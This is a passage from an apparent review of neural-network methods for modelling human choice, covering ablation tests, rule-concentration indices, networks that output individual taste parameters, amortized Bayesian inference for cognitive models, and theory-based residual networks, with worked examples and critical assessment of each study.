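Another way to dissect a model is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the model or its input and measuring how much worse it predicts. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) tests whether we can infer that people paid little attention to rewards when a network predicts their choices almost as well without information about rewards. The test uses simulated choosers, for whom the right answer is known.

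The first task has four options with drifting payoffs, as in Eckstein and colleagues' experiment, and each chooser makes 200 choices. A chooser learns the value of each option with the standard update equation and then scores it as

w · (scaled value) + (1 − w) · (bonus or penalty for repeating the last choice)

The chooser takes the option with the highest score 90% of the time and picks at random otherwise. Xie used seven values of w between 0 and 1. For each value, Xie trained four models on the choices of 1,000 simulated choosers and tested them on 250 others. The models were a recurrent network, a transformer (the type of network behind language models), a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a simple reinforcement-learning model with the same update equation as the choosers.

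For the ablation, Xie kept each chooser's past choices but replaced the rewards with another chooser's. Applying the same swap to the true decision rule shows how much the predictions should change. The response error, in the last column of the table, measures how far a model's changes in choice probabilities differ from the true rule's. The prediction error is the average of −ln(p), as before. These figures are for w = 1, where choices depend only on learned rewards.

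| Model | Prediction error | Increase after the swap | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True decision rule | 0.356 | 2.067 | 0 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.392 | 0.194 | 0.539 |
| Recurrent network | 0.412 | 0.458 | 0.501 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.084 | 0.592 |
| Simple reinforcement learning | 0.556 | – | 0.407 |

Llama predicts almost as well as the true rule, yet the swap hurts it less than a tenth as much. A researcher who saw only Llama's result might conclude that rewards hardly mattered to these choosers, even though their choices depended only on rewards. The networks can predict choices without seeing rewards because past choices carry much of the same information. Someone who keeps choosing an option has probably been doing well with it. A version of Llama trained without rewards had an error of 0.475, compared with 1.386 for guessing.

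The simple model predicted worst, but its response to the swap was closest to the true rule's. In Xie's second task, choosers searched a grid of 25 squares in which neighbouring squares had similar payoffs. Llama beat the simple model on both accuracy and faithfulness there, so the trade-off between the two isn't general. The simple model shares an update equation with the choosers in the first task, which may explain its success, but it cannot generalize between neighbouring squares in the second.

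The size of an ablation effect also depends on how one removes the information. On a separate set of choosers, replacing every reward with 50 instead of another chooser's rewards roughly halved the effect on the true rule, from 2.060 to 1.043. Deleting the rewards from the transformer's input raised its error by 0.257 even at w = 0, where rewards had no influence on choice. So an ablation can make an irrelevant input look important, as well as the reverse.

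Xie did not test one-off gambles, which have no earlier choices to substitute for the missing input. But the features of a gamble also overlap, and in *Psychological Forest* the remaining features could partly compensate for a removed one. Xie's remedy is to try an ablation on simulated choosers first, which can expose a bad inference but can't establish how people decide. Xie's results do not count against every way of dissecting a network. Eckstein and colleagues, for example, also checked whether their model's simulated choices reproduced patterns in human behaviour.

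### Whether choices compress into a few rules

Researchers can also look for structure in the choices without training a network. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, asks how far a few simple rules can explain a person's choices, and whether the standard theories would produce choices that look equally simple.

There are eight rules, none with adjustable parameters. Three compare the gambles' worst, best or most likely outcomes. The salience rule follows the largest contrast between payoffs, the regret rule minimizes the largest gain one might miss, and the disappointment rule avoids the gamble whose worst outcome falls furthest below its most likely one. The last two take the left or the right option. Each choice is assigned to one rule that would have produced it, so that as many choices as possible fall under the same few rules. The rule concentration index is the sum of the squares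 of each rule's share of the choices. It is 1 if one rule accounts for every choice. If salience accounts for seven of ten choices and "take the right option" for the other three, the index is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

Some concentration is inevitable, since the left and right rules together can always account for every choice. Seror therefore fits a theory to each person, simulates 500 sets of choices from it on the same problems, and computes the index for each set. The theory is rejected for a person if their index is higher than nearly all the simulated ones. Among 686 people in CPC18, with about 517 choices each, cumulative prospect theory is rejected for 61.5% at the 5% level and BEAST for 52.9%. Salience and the most likely outcome together account for 71% of the concentration above the inevitable minimum, and adding regret raises this to 82%.

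The effect behind these rejection rates is smaller than the rates suggest. The average index is 0.545 and the inevitable minimum averages 0.517, so the excess is 0.028 on a scale that runs to 1. In CPC15 the excess is only 0.006. The rates also depend on treating each person's set of problems as fixed. When Seror resampled the problems as well as the choices, the share of people for whom the test rejected prospect theory fell to 22.7%. Among the quarter of people with the lowest excess, choices show no concentration beyond the minimum, yet the test rejects prospect theory for half of them, so rejection can't always mean that someone follows a few rules.

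The theories were also at some disadvantage. The version of prospect theory had no loss aversion parameter, and BEAST used its published settings for the whole population rather than settings fitted to each person. Both comparisons assume that repeated choices in the same problem are independent. Someone who settles on an option and sticks with it for all twenty trials will produce more lopsided choice rates than independent draws would, and lopsided rates are easier to fit with a single rule. The comparisons may therefore reject a theory because of the assumed noise rather than the values the theory assigns to the options. Seror cautions that the index does not identify the rules people actually use.

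In a third dataset, 139 people made 70 choices each, with no repetition or feedback. The test rejected prospect theory for 14% of them, but for only 1.4% when each person could have their own reference point, such as the expected value or the best payoff they could be sure of getting. The test has limited power with so few choices per person, but much of what looked like the use of simple rules in these data could equally be differences between people in what they count as a loss.

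## Networks that output each person's parameters

The networks of Peterson and colleagues learn curves for a whole population, and adapting them to one person means adjusting many weights at once. Another design lets a few structural parameters differ between people. A network takes a person's characteristics, such as age and income, and outputs that person's parameters. A fixed economic formula then turns the parameters and the options into a choice probability. For a yes-or-no choice, the formula is usually the logistic rule:

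P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(x) + b(x) · t)))

Here x is the person's characteristics and t is the feature of the offer that varies, such as the interest rate on a loan. The intercept a(x) is the person's general inclination to accept, and the slope b(x) is their reaction to t. Suppose the network outputs a = −2.4 and b = −5 for Anna, and a = −2 and b = −10 for Ben. At a rate of 8%, each has a 5.7% chance of applying for the loan. At 12%, Anna's chance falls to 4.7% and Ben's to 3.9%.

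Nobody knows the true parameters, so the network learns them from choices. If y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the slope of the error is P − y with respect to a, and (P − y) · t with respect to b. Training uses these slopes to adjust the network's weights. An application at 12% therefore pushes b upward about 1.5 times as strongly as an application at 8%, and it also changes the parameters of similar customers.

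The network takes a description of a person and outputs that person's parameters for the formula. The formula's output is the final prediction, with no neural residual added. *Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks* (2025) instead uses a network trained on simulations to estimate parameters from a whole dataset of choices.

### The value of travel time

*A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (Han, Zegras and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to travel. In their model, TasteNet-MNL, a network with one hidden layer outputs a person's "tastes", the weights they put on features such as journey time. A multinomial logit (MNL) then adds up the weighted features of each option and applies the softmax rule. Han and colleagues fixed the weight on cost at −1, so reversing the sign of the weight on time gives the amount a person would pay to save a minute.

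An unconstrained network might give some people a positive time weight, which would imply that they enjoy delays. To prevent this, TasteNet passes the raw output r for a time weight through a function that is never positive, such as −exp(−r). This transformation guarantees the right sign even for new people, whereas penalizing wrong signs during training would not.

Han and colleagues first tested the model on 14,000 simulated choices between two options, using 10,000 of them for training. The true weight on time was

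−0.1 − 0.5·inc − 0.1·full + 0.05·flex − 0.2·inc·full + 0.05·inc·flex + 0.1·full·flex

where inc is income, full is 1 for people with a full-time job, and flex is 1 for people with flexible hours. TasteNet received the three characteristics but not this formula. The last column of the table is for 200 new simulated people.

| Model | Correct predictions on test choices | Average error in the value of time |
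|---|---|---|
| Logit without the three products | 72.2% | 13.9% |
| Logit with only inc·full | 72.4% | 9.9% |
| TasteNet-MNL | 78.6% | 1.6% |
| Logit with the true formula | 78.5% | 1.5% |

Two further logits allowed the weight on time to vary randomly between people. The simulation had no such random variation, but both logits estimated a statistically significant amount, because they left out the products of characteristics and the resulting differences between people looked random. TasteNet avoided this error, but the test favoured it. The simulated people chose by the logit formula that TasteNet assumes, so the network only had to learn one function of three characteristics.

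The real data came from a Swiss survey about the Swissmetro, a proposed magnetic underground railway. About 1,200 travellers each made nine hypothetical choices between the train, the Swissmetro and, if they had one, a car. The table shows the average value of time in Swiss francs per minute.

| | Simple logit | Logit in which every taste depends on every characteristic | TasteNet-MNL |
|---|---|---|---|
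| Train | 1.34 | 1.85 | 2.33 |
| Swissmetro | 1.40 | 1.51 | 1.76 |
| Car | 1.02 | 1.35 | 1.69 |
| Correct predictions on test choices | 66.0% | 67.8% | 70.3% |

Han and colleagues trust TasteNet's higher values because it predicts better. But they split the data randomly by choice rather than by traveller, so most people had choices in both the training and the test data. The characteristics can combine in thousands of ways and there were only about 1,200 people, so the network may have partly learned to recognize individuals. The higher averages also come from a long tail of people with very high values. The exponential function makes such values more likely, since changing the raw output from −1 to −2 raises the value of time from 2.7 to 7.4.

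The two models give nearly the same estimates for the population. If the Swissmetro journey takes 1% longer, its share of travellers falls by 0.44% according to TasteNet and 0.41% according to the more detailed logit. But for individual travellers, the estimates differ by 0.23 percentage points on average, more than half the size of the effect. So the two models, though both look reasonable, would give quite different estimates of what a particular traveller's time is worth.

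### The model layer

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2026) generalize this design in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*. Their network's hidden layers receive only the characteristics x and feed a parameter layer, which holds the theory's parameters, such as a(x) and b(x). A model layer combines these with t and the observed choice to compute the structural loss, which is the theory's measure of error. For the yes-or-no formula, this loss is the average of −ln(p), which Xie also used to measure prediction error. Researchers can use any theory whose loss they can write as a smooth function of its parameters.

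They show why the formula matters using data from a South African lender that sent customers loan offers at randomly chosen interest rates. They fitted random forests, an ordinary network and a logit to predict, from the rate alone, the share of customers who applied. The smoother forest, the network and the logit all gave plausible curves within the range of rates offered. Beyond that range, the forest predicted the same demand at any rate, so the most profitable rate was infinite, and the network's demand curve departed sharply from the logit's. Only the logit gave a reasonable optimum. This is a good argument for using some formula, but it doesn't show that the logistic one is right, since there were no choices at higher rates to check it against.

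Farrell and colleagues also prove that the learned parameter functions approach the true ones as the data grow. The speed depends on how smooth the true functions are and how many continuous characteristics they involve. The number of variables in the formula doesn't affect the speed, because the network doesn't have to learn how those variables affect choice. For functions with two bounded derivatives, ten times as much data cuts the bound on the squared error by a factor of about 4.6 with two continuous characteristics but only about 1.9 with ten, ignoring a logarithmic term. The theorem assumes that the formula is correct and that the data can determine its parameters.

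### Confidence intervals for averages

Averaging the network's estimates over people also averages in its mistakes, and a standard confidence interval takes no account of them. Farrell and colleagues therefore correct each person's contribution to the average:

corrected value = H − H′ · Λ(x)⁻¹ · ℓ′

H is the quantity of interest, such as the slope b(x), and H′ measures how it changes with the parameters. ℓ′ is the slope of the loss at the person's actual choice, and Λ(x) is the average curvature of the loss among people with the same characteristics.

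A formula with only an intercept, a, shows how the correction works. Suppose 6% of a group apply for a loan but the network predicts 5%. The network's estimate of a is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, while the true value is −2.75. The correction for each person is (y − 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.95), where y is 1 if the person applies and 0 if not. Its average across the group is 0.21. Adding this average to the estimate gives −2.73, which reduces the error from 0.19 to 0.02.

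The intervals are valid only if the researcher fits the network on one part of the data and applies the correction to another, then rotates the parts so that everyone contributes. People with the same characteristics must also have faced different rates, because otherwise a and b cannot be separated and Λ(x) has no inverse. The theorem applies to averages over people, not to any one person's parameters.

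In the main application, the network learned both parameters for 40,507 high-risk customers of the lender, 2,371 of whom applied. The slope depended on eight customer characteristics, and the intercept depended on those eight plus eleven features of the advertisement. At the average rate of 8.4%, raising the rate by one percentage point lowered the share applying by an estimated 0.26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.35). An ordinary logit gave 0.25, so allowing for differences between customers hardly changed the average effect.

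The differences matter more for setting prices. Farrell and colleagues calculated the most profitable rate for each customer, which averaged 14.3% (13.3% to 15.3%). Expected profit was 4.95 cents for each one-dollar loan offered (4.61 to 5.30), and the corrected estimate lay outside the interval calculated without the correction. These intervals allow for the network's errors but not for a wrong formula. That omission is serious because the recommended rates are far above the average rate offered. The intervals also treat the estimated risk of default as exact, although it is based on only 280 defaults.

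A customer's slope can be flat because they need the money at almost any interest rate, or because they overlooked the rate in the letter. The formula can't distinguish the two, and the profit calculation gives a higher rate in both cases. A lender that used this calculation could charge people more because they overlooked the rate.

### How reliable the intervals are

*Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models* (Hetzenecker and Osterhaus, 2022) tested the method on simulated choices, which a known logit formula generated from the Swissmetro travellers' real characteristics and journeys. In each of 1,000 simulations, they checked whether the 95% interval contained the true average weight on cost. All rows except the last use about 6,800 choices.

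| Method | Intervals containing the true value | Average standard error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the true formula | 94% | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Logit with the same weights for everyone | 0% | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Network without the correction | 99% | 0.61 | −0.18 |
| Corrected, one split of the data | 93% | 6.85 | −4.95 |
| Corrected, median of five splits | 94% | 1.61 | −0.29 |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 42% | 0.32 | −0.41 |
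| Corrected, median of five splits, 50,000 travellers | 94% | 0.50 | −0.05 |

With a single split, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but only because they were very wide. Λ(x) is sometimes almost impossible to invert, and a few extreme values then dominate the average. Splitting the data five times and taking the median solved most of this problem. Penalizing large weights in the network that estimates Λ(x) made the intervals narrower, but most of them missed the true value.

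Even with five splits, the method detected the effect of cost in only 48% of the smaller simulations, whereas the logit with the true formula always detected it. When Hetzenecker and Osterhaus applied the method to the travellers' real choices, the average weight on time was −1.80 with a standard error of 2.12. None of the average weights on cost, time and frequency differed significantly from zero. A survey with thousands of choices was therefore too small for the method to establish that travellers dislike longer travel times on average, and it can hardly show how much a particular traveller dislikes them.

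### From travel and credit to risk

*Functional effects models* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2025) later extended the design to repeated choices, using either a neural network or boosted trees to learn each person's intercept, slopes or both from their characteristics. A traditional model that estimates a separate intercept for each person is unreliable when there are few choices per person, and it has no intercept for someone new. Learning the intercepts from characteristics avoids both problems. In a simulation, the method recovered each person's true parameters. On a large set of real journeys, the predictions were marginally best when the model had personal intercepts but assumed that everyone responds to time and cost in the same way. Good prediction therefore didn't require personal slopes, though they would be needed to compare how much different people value their time.

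All of these models give the same parameters to two people with the same recorded characteristics. If the two people's true parameters differ, the estimates may be wrong for both.

*Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) puts a network inside a model of people who plan ahead. Such a network is much harder to train because conventional methods would have to solve the planning problem again at every training step.

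*Personalized Decision Modeling* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed utility formula with one that a language model proposes for each demographic group. Further prompts then adapt it to individuals in words. On a sample of 500 Swissmetro travellers, the full system predicted 81% of choices correctly, compared with 66% for the group formulas alone and 61% for an ordinary logit. Most of the gain thus depended on the verbal stage, which has no structural parameters. When the formulas differ between groups, comparing the groups' parameters is also no longer meaningful.

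A researcher could study risk in the same way by having the network output loss aversion and response sensitivity and putting prospect theory in the model layer. Researchers more often estimate such parameters from each person's own choices. For example, the theory-based model in *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (2025) uses separate risk parameters for gains and losses for each person.

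Characteristics seem to carry some information about these parameters. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (2024) summarizes earlier studies in which age and education correlated with estimated risk aversion. In a Dutch study, they also correlated with loss aversion and probability weighting. But education might either change how much people mind a risk or help them work out what the risk is.

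### Numeracy mistaken for risk aversion

Suppose people choose between a sure amount c and an even chance of 100 or nothing, according to

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (50 − ρ − c)))

The risk premium ρ is the gamble's average payoff minus what the gamble is worth to the person, and s is the response sensitivity. Everyone in this example is risk-neutral, so ρ is zero. The sensitivity is 0.1 for numerate people and 0.02 for less numerate people, who find the comparison harder.

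A researcher assumes that s is 0.1 for everyone and trains a network to predict ρ from numeracy. The last column shows the risk premium that would fit the less numerate group's choices at each sure amount.

| Sure amount | Numerate people who gamble | Less numerate people who gamble | Risk premium inferred for the less numerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 88% | 60% | 16 |
| 70 | 12% | 40% | −16 |

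If the experiment offers only the sure 30, less numerate people appear to dislike risk, and an adviser who believed the estimate would steer them towards safe options they don't prefer. If it offers only the sure 70, they appear to enjoy risk. If it offers both amounts, a network that can output both s and ρ will correctly estimate a sensitivity of 0.02 and no risk premium.

TasteNet's fixed weight on cost has the same effect as assuming that everyone has the same s. If some travellers choose more erratically than others, the difference affects their other estimated weights, including the value of time. In the loan model, the slope varies from person to person, but it combines sensitivity with dislike of interest. Ben's slope is twice Anna's, so he may mind interest twice as much or choose twice as consistently.

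Letting sensitivity vary does not distinguish a systematic mistake from a dislike of risk. Someone who mistakes a 50% chance for a 34% chance will value the gamble at 34. Whatever sure amount is offered instead, their choices will match those of an equally consistent person who understands the odds and has a risk premium of 16. If poor numeracy causes the mistake, a network can predict this apparent premium from numeracy as well as it could predict a real dislike of risk.

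## Fitting cognitive models with networks trained on simulations

To estimate one person's loss aversion, rather than a single value for everyone of the same age and income, researchers need that person's own choices. Traditionally, they search for the parameter values that best explain those choices and repeat the search for each person. Amortized inference replaces the search with a neural network. Researchers train the network once on choices simulated from a theory, and it can then estimate the theory's parameters from any new set of choices almost instantly. The method is called "amortized" because the large amount of computation needed for training is spread over all later uses.

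### From simulated choosers to a posterior

Suppose people choose according to prospect theory and differ in three parameters: loss aversion λ, the exponent γ in the weighting function, and the response sensitivity s. Each person makes the same 200 choices between gambles. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx, 2024) describes the basic workflow, which has five steps in this example.

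1. Draw the three parameters from a prior, a distribution over the values people might plausibly have. One draw might be λ = 1.5, γ = 0.7 and s = 0.1.
2. Simulate the 200 choices. With these parameters and a value exponent of 0.88, the 150/100 gamble is worth about −1.9, so the simulated chooser accepts it with a probability of 45%.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times, and store each set of choices with the parameters that produced it.
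4. Train two networks together. The summary network compresses the 200 choices into a few numbers, and the inference network turns those numbers into a posterior, a probability distribution over λ, γ and s.
5. Feed in a real person's 200 choices and read off the posterior.

Training minimizes the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability density that the network's posterior gives to the parameters that produced the choices. To see why this works, suppose λ can only be 1 (no loss aversion) or 2.25, everything else is known, and the only choice is whether to accept the 150/100 gamble. By the earlier calculations, 70% of choosers with a λ of 1 accept it, against 8% of those with a λ of 2.25. Out of 1,000 simulated choosers of each kind, about 700 and 80 accept, so about 90% of acceptances come from choosers with a λ of 1. A network that minimizes the average will therefore learn to give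 λ = 1 a probability of about 90% after an acceptance, which matches Bayes's rule. This probability depends on the prior, and would be 49% if the simulation had nine choosers with a λ of 2.25 for every one with a λ of 1.

In amortized inference, the network takes choices and outputs the theory's parameters, whereas Bourgin and colleagues' pretrained network takes gambles and predicts choices. Training for amortized inference uses no human choices. The theory is still the account of how people choose. Sokratous, Fitch and Kvam (2023), in *How to ask twenty questions and win*, stress that the black box affects only their estimation method, not their theory.

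Prospect theory with a logistic choice rule doesn't really need a network trained on simulations, because a formula gives the probability of any set of choices and conventional methods can use it to fit the model. According to *Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks*, networks should bring clear gains mainly when the alternative requires very heavy simulation. That would include theories like the original BEAST. A network can also replace just the slowest part of the calculation. In *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024), the network approximates the best action for someone with given beliefs, uncertainty and costs of effort, and a statistical model then infers those quantities from behaviour.

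### Recovery and calibration

Researchers can't directly observe a real person's loss aversion, so they first test the network on simulated choosers whose parameters they know. They compare the network's estimates with the true values, which is called a parameter recovery test. Wu and colleagues did this for the drift diffusion model, the best-known evidence-accumulation model. In these models, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice, so they predict response times as well as choices.

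Using 200 simulated decisions, the network estimated the speed of accumulation with a typical error of 0.113 and the distance between the two thresholds with a typical error of 0.076. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard but slower method, had errors of 0.115 and 0.081. It also failed to converge for 29 of the 500 datasets, which Wu and colleagues left out of the comparison. The summary network had learned information that closely matched three statistics an older method uses to calculate the parameters directly: the share of correct responses and the mean and variance of their response times. A random forest could predict all three from the summary network's output, with correlations above 0.9.

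Simulation-based calibration tests whether the posteriors are the right width. For each simulated chooser, the researcher draws parameter values from the posterior and counts how many fall below the true value. If the posteriors are right, every count is equally likely, and 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. An excess of very low and very high counts means the posteriors are too narrow.

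Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Posterior SBC* that an inaccurate network can pass this test because opposite errors in different regions of the prior can cancel out. A network that learned nothing from the choices and always returned the prior would also pass if researchers checked only the parameters. Säilynoja and colleagues propose repeating the test around the real data. The researcher draws parameters from the person's posterior, simulates more choices, and estimates again from the real and simulated choices together. The original draws should then be spread evenly among draws from the new posterior. This checks the network for people similar to the one being studied, which matters more to most users than its average performance.

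### Risk preferences from twenty prices

Sokratous and colleagues applied the method to risk, using prices instead of choices. Their 300 participants, a demographically representative US sample, stated the most they would hypothetically pay for each of 20 gambles, such as a 35% chance of winning $12. In the model, a person starts from a price influenced by the prize and then repeatedly imagines winning or getting nothing. Each imagined outcome moves the price up or down until one price has enough support. A parameter α sets the curvature of the price scale. When α is below 1, the step from $0 to $1 feels bigger than the step from $18 to $19. Four other parameters describe the starting point, its strength, the support a price needs, and the time spent on anything other than deciding.

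This model has no formula for the probability of a price. Sokratous and colleagues estimate that older methods would have needed months to fit all 300 people, but simulating the data and training the network took minutes.

The model is also meant to separate what people value from how they respond. In one example, it predicts a price of about $7.23 for a 40% chance of $15 and only $6.50 for a 90% chance of $7, although the second gamble has the higher expected utility. People often show this reversal, pricing one gamble higher but choosing the other. Sokratous and colleagues attribute it to anchoring on the prize rather than a change in what people value. But this explanation is an assumption of the theory, and the estimates of α depend on it.

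To test recovery, they trained networks on three populations of simulated choosers: the original, a narrow one that varied less in α, and a wide one that varied much more.

| Network trained on | Tested on | Correlation between true and estimated α |
|---|---|---|
| Original population | Original | 0.94 |
| Original population | Narrow | 0.76 |
| Original population | Wide | 0.73 |
| Narrow population | Wide | 0.34 |
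| Wide population | Narrow | 0.35 |

Twenty prices are therefore enough to estimate α well, provided that the simulated population resembles the real one. The two may have differed, because the participants' estimates of α averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.32, whereas the original simulated population had a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The estimates for real people are probably less accurate than the correlation of 0.94 suggests.

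The estimated need for support and the time spent on other things were also unusually high. Sokratous and colleagues attribute this to the slider on which people entered their prices. If they are right, the estimated need for support, which is meant to measure caution, partly reflected how long people took to use the mouse.

### One network for many models

A network trained for 20 particular gambles can't be used for 30 others. Wu, Gao and colleagues (*Divide-and-conquer*, 2026) avoid a similar restriction for the drift diffusion model by splitting an experiment into pairs of conditions, applying one network to each pair, and combining the posteriors. This works because the model treats every trial as independent. In simulations, the method was about as accurate as MCMC.

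*Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (Huang, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) goes much further with CogFormerV2, a single network that covers more than 14.6 billion model configurations. A configuration specifies which parameters to estimate and which features of the experiment can change them. All the configurations belong to three families of evidence-accumulation models, so the network does not cover theories like prospect theory. Training took about a day on one graphics processor and used 192 million simulated datasets, so it included at most 1.3% of the configurations.

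On 1,000 randomly chosen configurations, the recovery error was 0.077, meaning that draws from the posterior typically missed the true value by 7.7% of the range of true values. The calibration error was 0.021, so intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, within roughly two percentage points. Huang and colleagues also compared CogFormerV2 with networks they trained for one configuration each, using BayesFlow, the software library of Radev et al. (2023).

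| Type of response | Recovery error, single-model networks | Recovery error, CogFormerV2 | Calibration error, single-model networks | Calibration error, CogFormerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two options | 0.046 | 0.054 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| One of several options | 0.075 | 0.082 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| A point on a continuous scale | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.013 | 0.020 |

The loss of accuracy is small, and most researchers would probably accept it to avoid retraining a network whenever they revise a model. Outside the three families, CogFormerV2 needs more training. Its calibration error on a fourth family fell from 0.235 to 0.024 after another 12.8 million simulations, although its parameter estimates remained less accurate than those of single-model networks.

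Huang and colleagues reused CogFormerV2's summary network for the attentional drift diffusion model and trained a new inference network. It recovered the other parameters but not the attentional discount, which sets how much less evidence counts when it is about the option a person isn't looking at. This failure is particularly relevant to inferring what people want, because the discount indicates how far a choice depended on where the person happened to look.

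A network built specifically for the model failed in the same way, which suggests that the simulated data do not determine the parameter. Without this second network, Huang and colleagues could not have ruled out that CogFormerV2's summaries had discarded the necessary information. They know of no general method for distinguishing these two problems.

### Careless responses

Real data contain responses that the theory doesn't describe, such as clicks by people who haven't read the question. Wu and colleagues added one such response to 200 simulated decisions. When that response was implausibly fast, the network underestimated the time spent on anything other than deciding and overestimated the distance between the thresholds.

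They simulated the carelessness too, replacing about 10% of the training trials with random guesses, whose response times came from a distribution with many extreme values. The resulting network gave reasonable estimates until about a quarter of the trials in one condition were bad. But training on these guesses also made the network 12% to 24% less accurate on clean data, depending on the parameter, and widened its posteriors.

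The difference appeared in data from an older experiment in which three people judged brightness and were told to be either fast or accurate. People who hurry should need less evidence before they respond. The robust network detected this pattern in the raw data, but a few extremely fast responses caused the standard network to miss it.

The same approach for the prospect-theory chooser would add a share of random guesses to the simulation, like g in Thomas and colleagues' model of online workers. Without these guesses, careless clicks would distort the network's estimates of the other parameters, probably by making sensitivity look low. But researchers must decide beforehand what carelessness looks like and how common it is. Wu and colleagues point out that some very slow responses may be genuine hesitation. CogFormerV2 estimates the share of careless trials, but its prior puts the average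 share at 2%. Fewer than one in a million of its simulated datasets would contain as much guessing as Thomas and colleagues estimated (27.6%).

### Preferences and search costs

Economists use the same idea for structural models, whose parameters describe preferences and costs. *Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks* trains the network on summary statistics the researcher picks, so it doesn't need a summary network. But its simulations use the products and customers of one real dataset, and researchers must retrain the network for every new dataset.

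Wei and Jiang (2025), in *Pre-Training Estimators for Structural Models*, removed this restriction for a model of online shopping. In the model, a shopper looks at a list of products, incurs a search cost for each click after the first, and may buy one product or nothing. The parameters describe how much shoppers value each product feature, how large their search cost is, and how attractive it is to buy nothing. Wei and Jiang trained a network on about a million simulated datasets with widely varying products and shoppers, then applied it to 12 real datasets.

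On simulated choices, the network was at least as accurate as simulated maximum likelihood, the usual method, and 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. On shoppers' actual choices, the two methods gave similar estimates. This is good evidence that the network estimates the model's parameters correctly, but it doesn't test whether the model is right, because both methods assume it is.

The model is attractive because it separates what shoppers dislike from what they never looked at. Someone who passes over a good product may not want it, or may not have thought it worth a click. The data don't always distinguish between such explanations. Wei and Jiang give the example of customers who search more at weekends, either because they find searching easier then or because buying nothing appeals to them less. As is common, they also fix the sizes of two random influences on utility, one that shoppers know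 before they click and one that they discover afterwards, because estimating both can be hard.

### Whether the theory describes people

Good recovery and calibration show that a network can find a theory's parameters if the theory is true, but not that the theory is true of people, because the simulated choosers follow it by construction. A network trained on prospect theory will return a λ for any 200 choices, including those of a BEAST chooser, who has no such parameter. If that chooser often refused gambles because they imagined the worst outcome, the posterior would probably indicate strong loss aversion and might well be narrow. Wu and colleagues warn that a wrong model causes larger estimation errors in amortized inference than in methods such as MCMC.

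Posterior predictive checks compare the theory with human data. The researcher draws parameters from a person's posterior, simulates the 200 choices with each draw, and compares the results with what the person did. Suppose the person accepted 30% of the gambles that involved a loss, but the acceptance rate in nearly all the simulations is between 45% and 60%. Then the fitted theory is missing something about losses, however well the network recovers λ in simulations. Säilynoja and colleagues note that the check is lenient because it tests the model on the same data used to fit it.

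Huang and colleagues ran such checks on three experiments with human participants. CogFormerV2's fits broadly reproduced the choices and response times but were less accurate for slow responses. In a task where people judged whether statements were true, the predicted response times were off by 110 milliseconds on average. Huang and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from the models rather than the network. They use the term "theory gap" for the difference between obtaining a posterior and establishing that a model's assumptions are adequate.

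Radev et al. describe how BayesFlow can train a network to recognize which of several candidate models best accounts for a dataset. This helps only a little, because even the best candidate may describe people's choices poorly.

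## Adding a neural residual to a theory

A posterior predictive check can show that a theory is missing something, but not what. One response is to keep the theory and train a network to supply the missing part. Wang, Mo and Zhao (2020), in *Theory-based residual neural networks*, calculate the value of each option as a weighted sum:

value = (1 − δ) · (theory's value) + δ · (network's value)

The softmax rule then turns these values into choice probabilities. The network receives the same information as the theory, so it can correct any part of the theory's prediction. The model reduces to the theory alone when δ is 0 and to the network alone when δ is 1.

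Under prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, the 150/100 gamble has a value of −24.2. If the network's weight δ is 0.1 and its output for the gamble is 60, the combined value is 0.9 × (−24.2) + 0.1 × 60 = −15.8. With a response sensitivity of 0.1, the predicted acceptance rate rises from 8% to 17%.

### Choosing δ

A small δ should keep the hybrid close to the theory, which helps if the theory is mostly right and the network would overfit, while a large δ suits a theory that explains little. Since a theory's quality isn't known in advance, Wang and colleagues tried 26 values of δ between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 and compared the hybrids' accuracy on test choices. They recommend choosing δ on a separate validation set. Their own best scores are slightly inflated because they used the same test choices to select δ and to compute the scores.

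They tested three theories. Linear utility adds up weighted features of a journey, such as its cost and duration. In their version of prospect theory, loss aversion and the shapes of both curves depend on a person's characteristics, such as age and schooling. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a delayed payment by β · exp(−r · t), where t is the delay, r is a discount rate, and β reduces the value of anything that isn't immediate.

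| Theory | Choices | Theory alone | Network alone | Best hybrid | Best δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 8,418 between five ways to travel in Singapore | 50.6% | 55.8% | 57.0% | 0.008 |
| Prospect theory | 5,249 between gambles in Vietnam | 69.2% | 88.3% | 89.2% | 0.9 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 5,340 between sooner and later payments in Vietnam | 56.7% | 71.2% | 77.6% | 0.05 |

The hybrids predict much better than the theories, but their advantage over the networks is less certain. For gambles, the hybrid correctly predicts about nine more of the 1,050 test choices than the network, a difference that could be due to chance. The theory clearly makes the network more accurate only for delayed payments. For travel, it mainly makes the network less overconfident. The network alone had an average −ln(p) of 2.861, worse than the 1.609 it would have scored by giving all five options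 equal probability. The hybrid scored 1.237 and linear utility 1.254.

Wang and colleagues treat the best δ as a measure of how complete a theory is. By this measure, linear utility and hyperbolic discounting are relatively complete and prospect theory is not. The accuracies don't support this, because adding a network improved hyperbolic discounting and prospect theory by similar amounts (20.9 and 20.0 percentage points), although their best values of δ were far apart.

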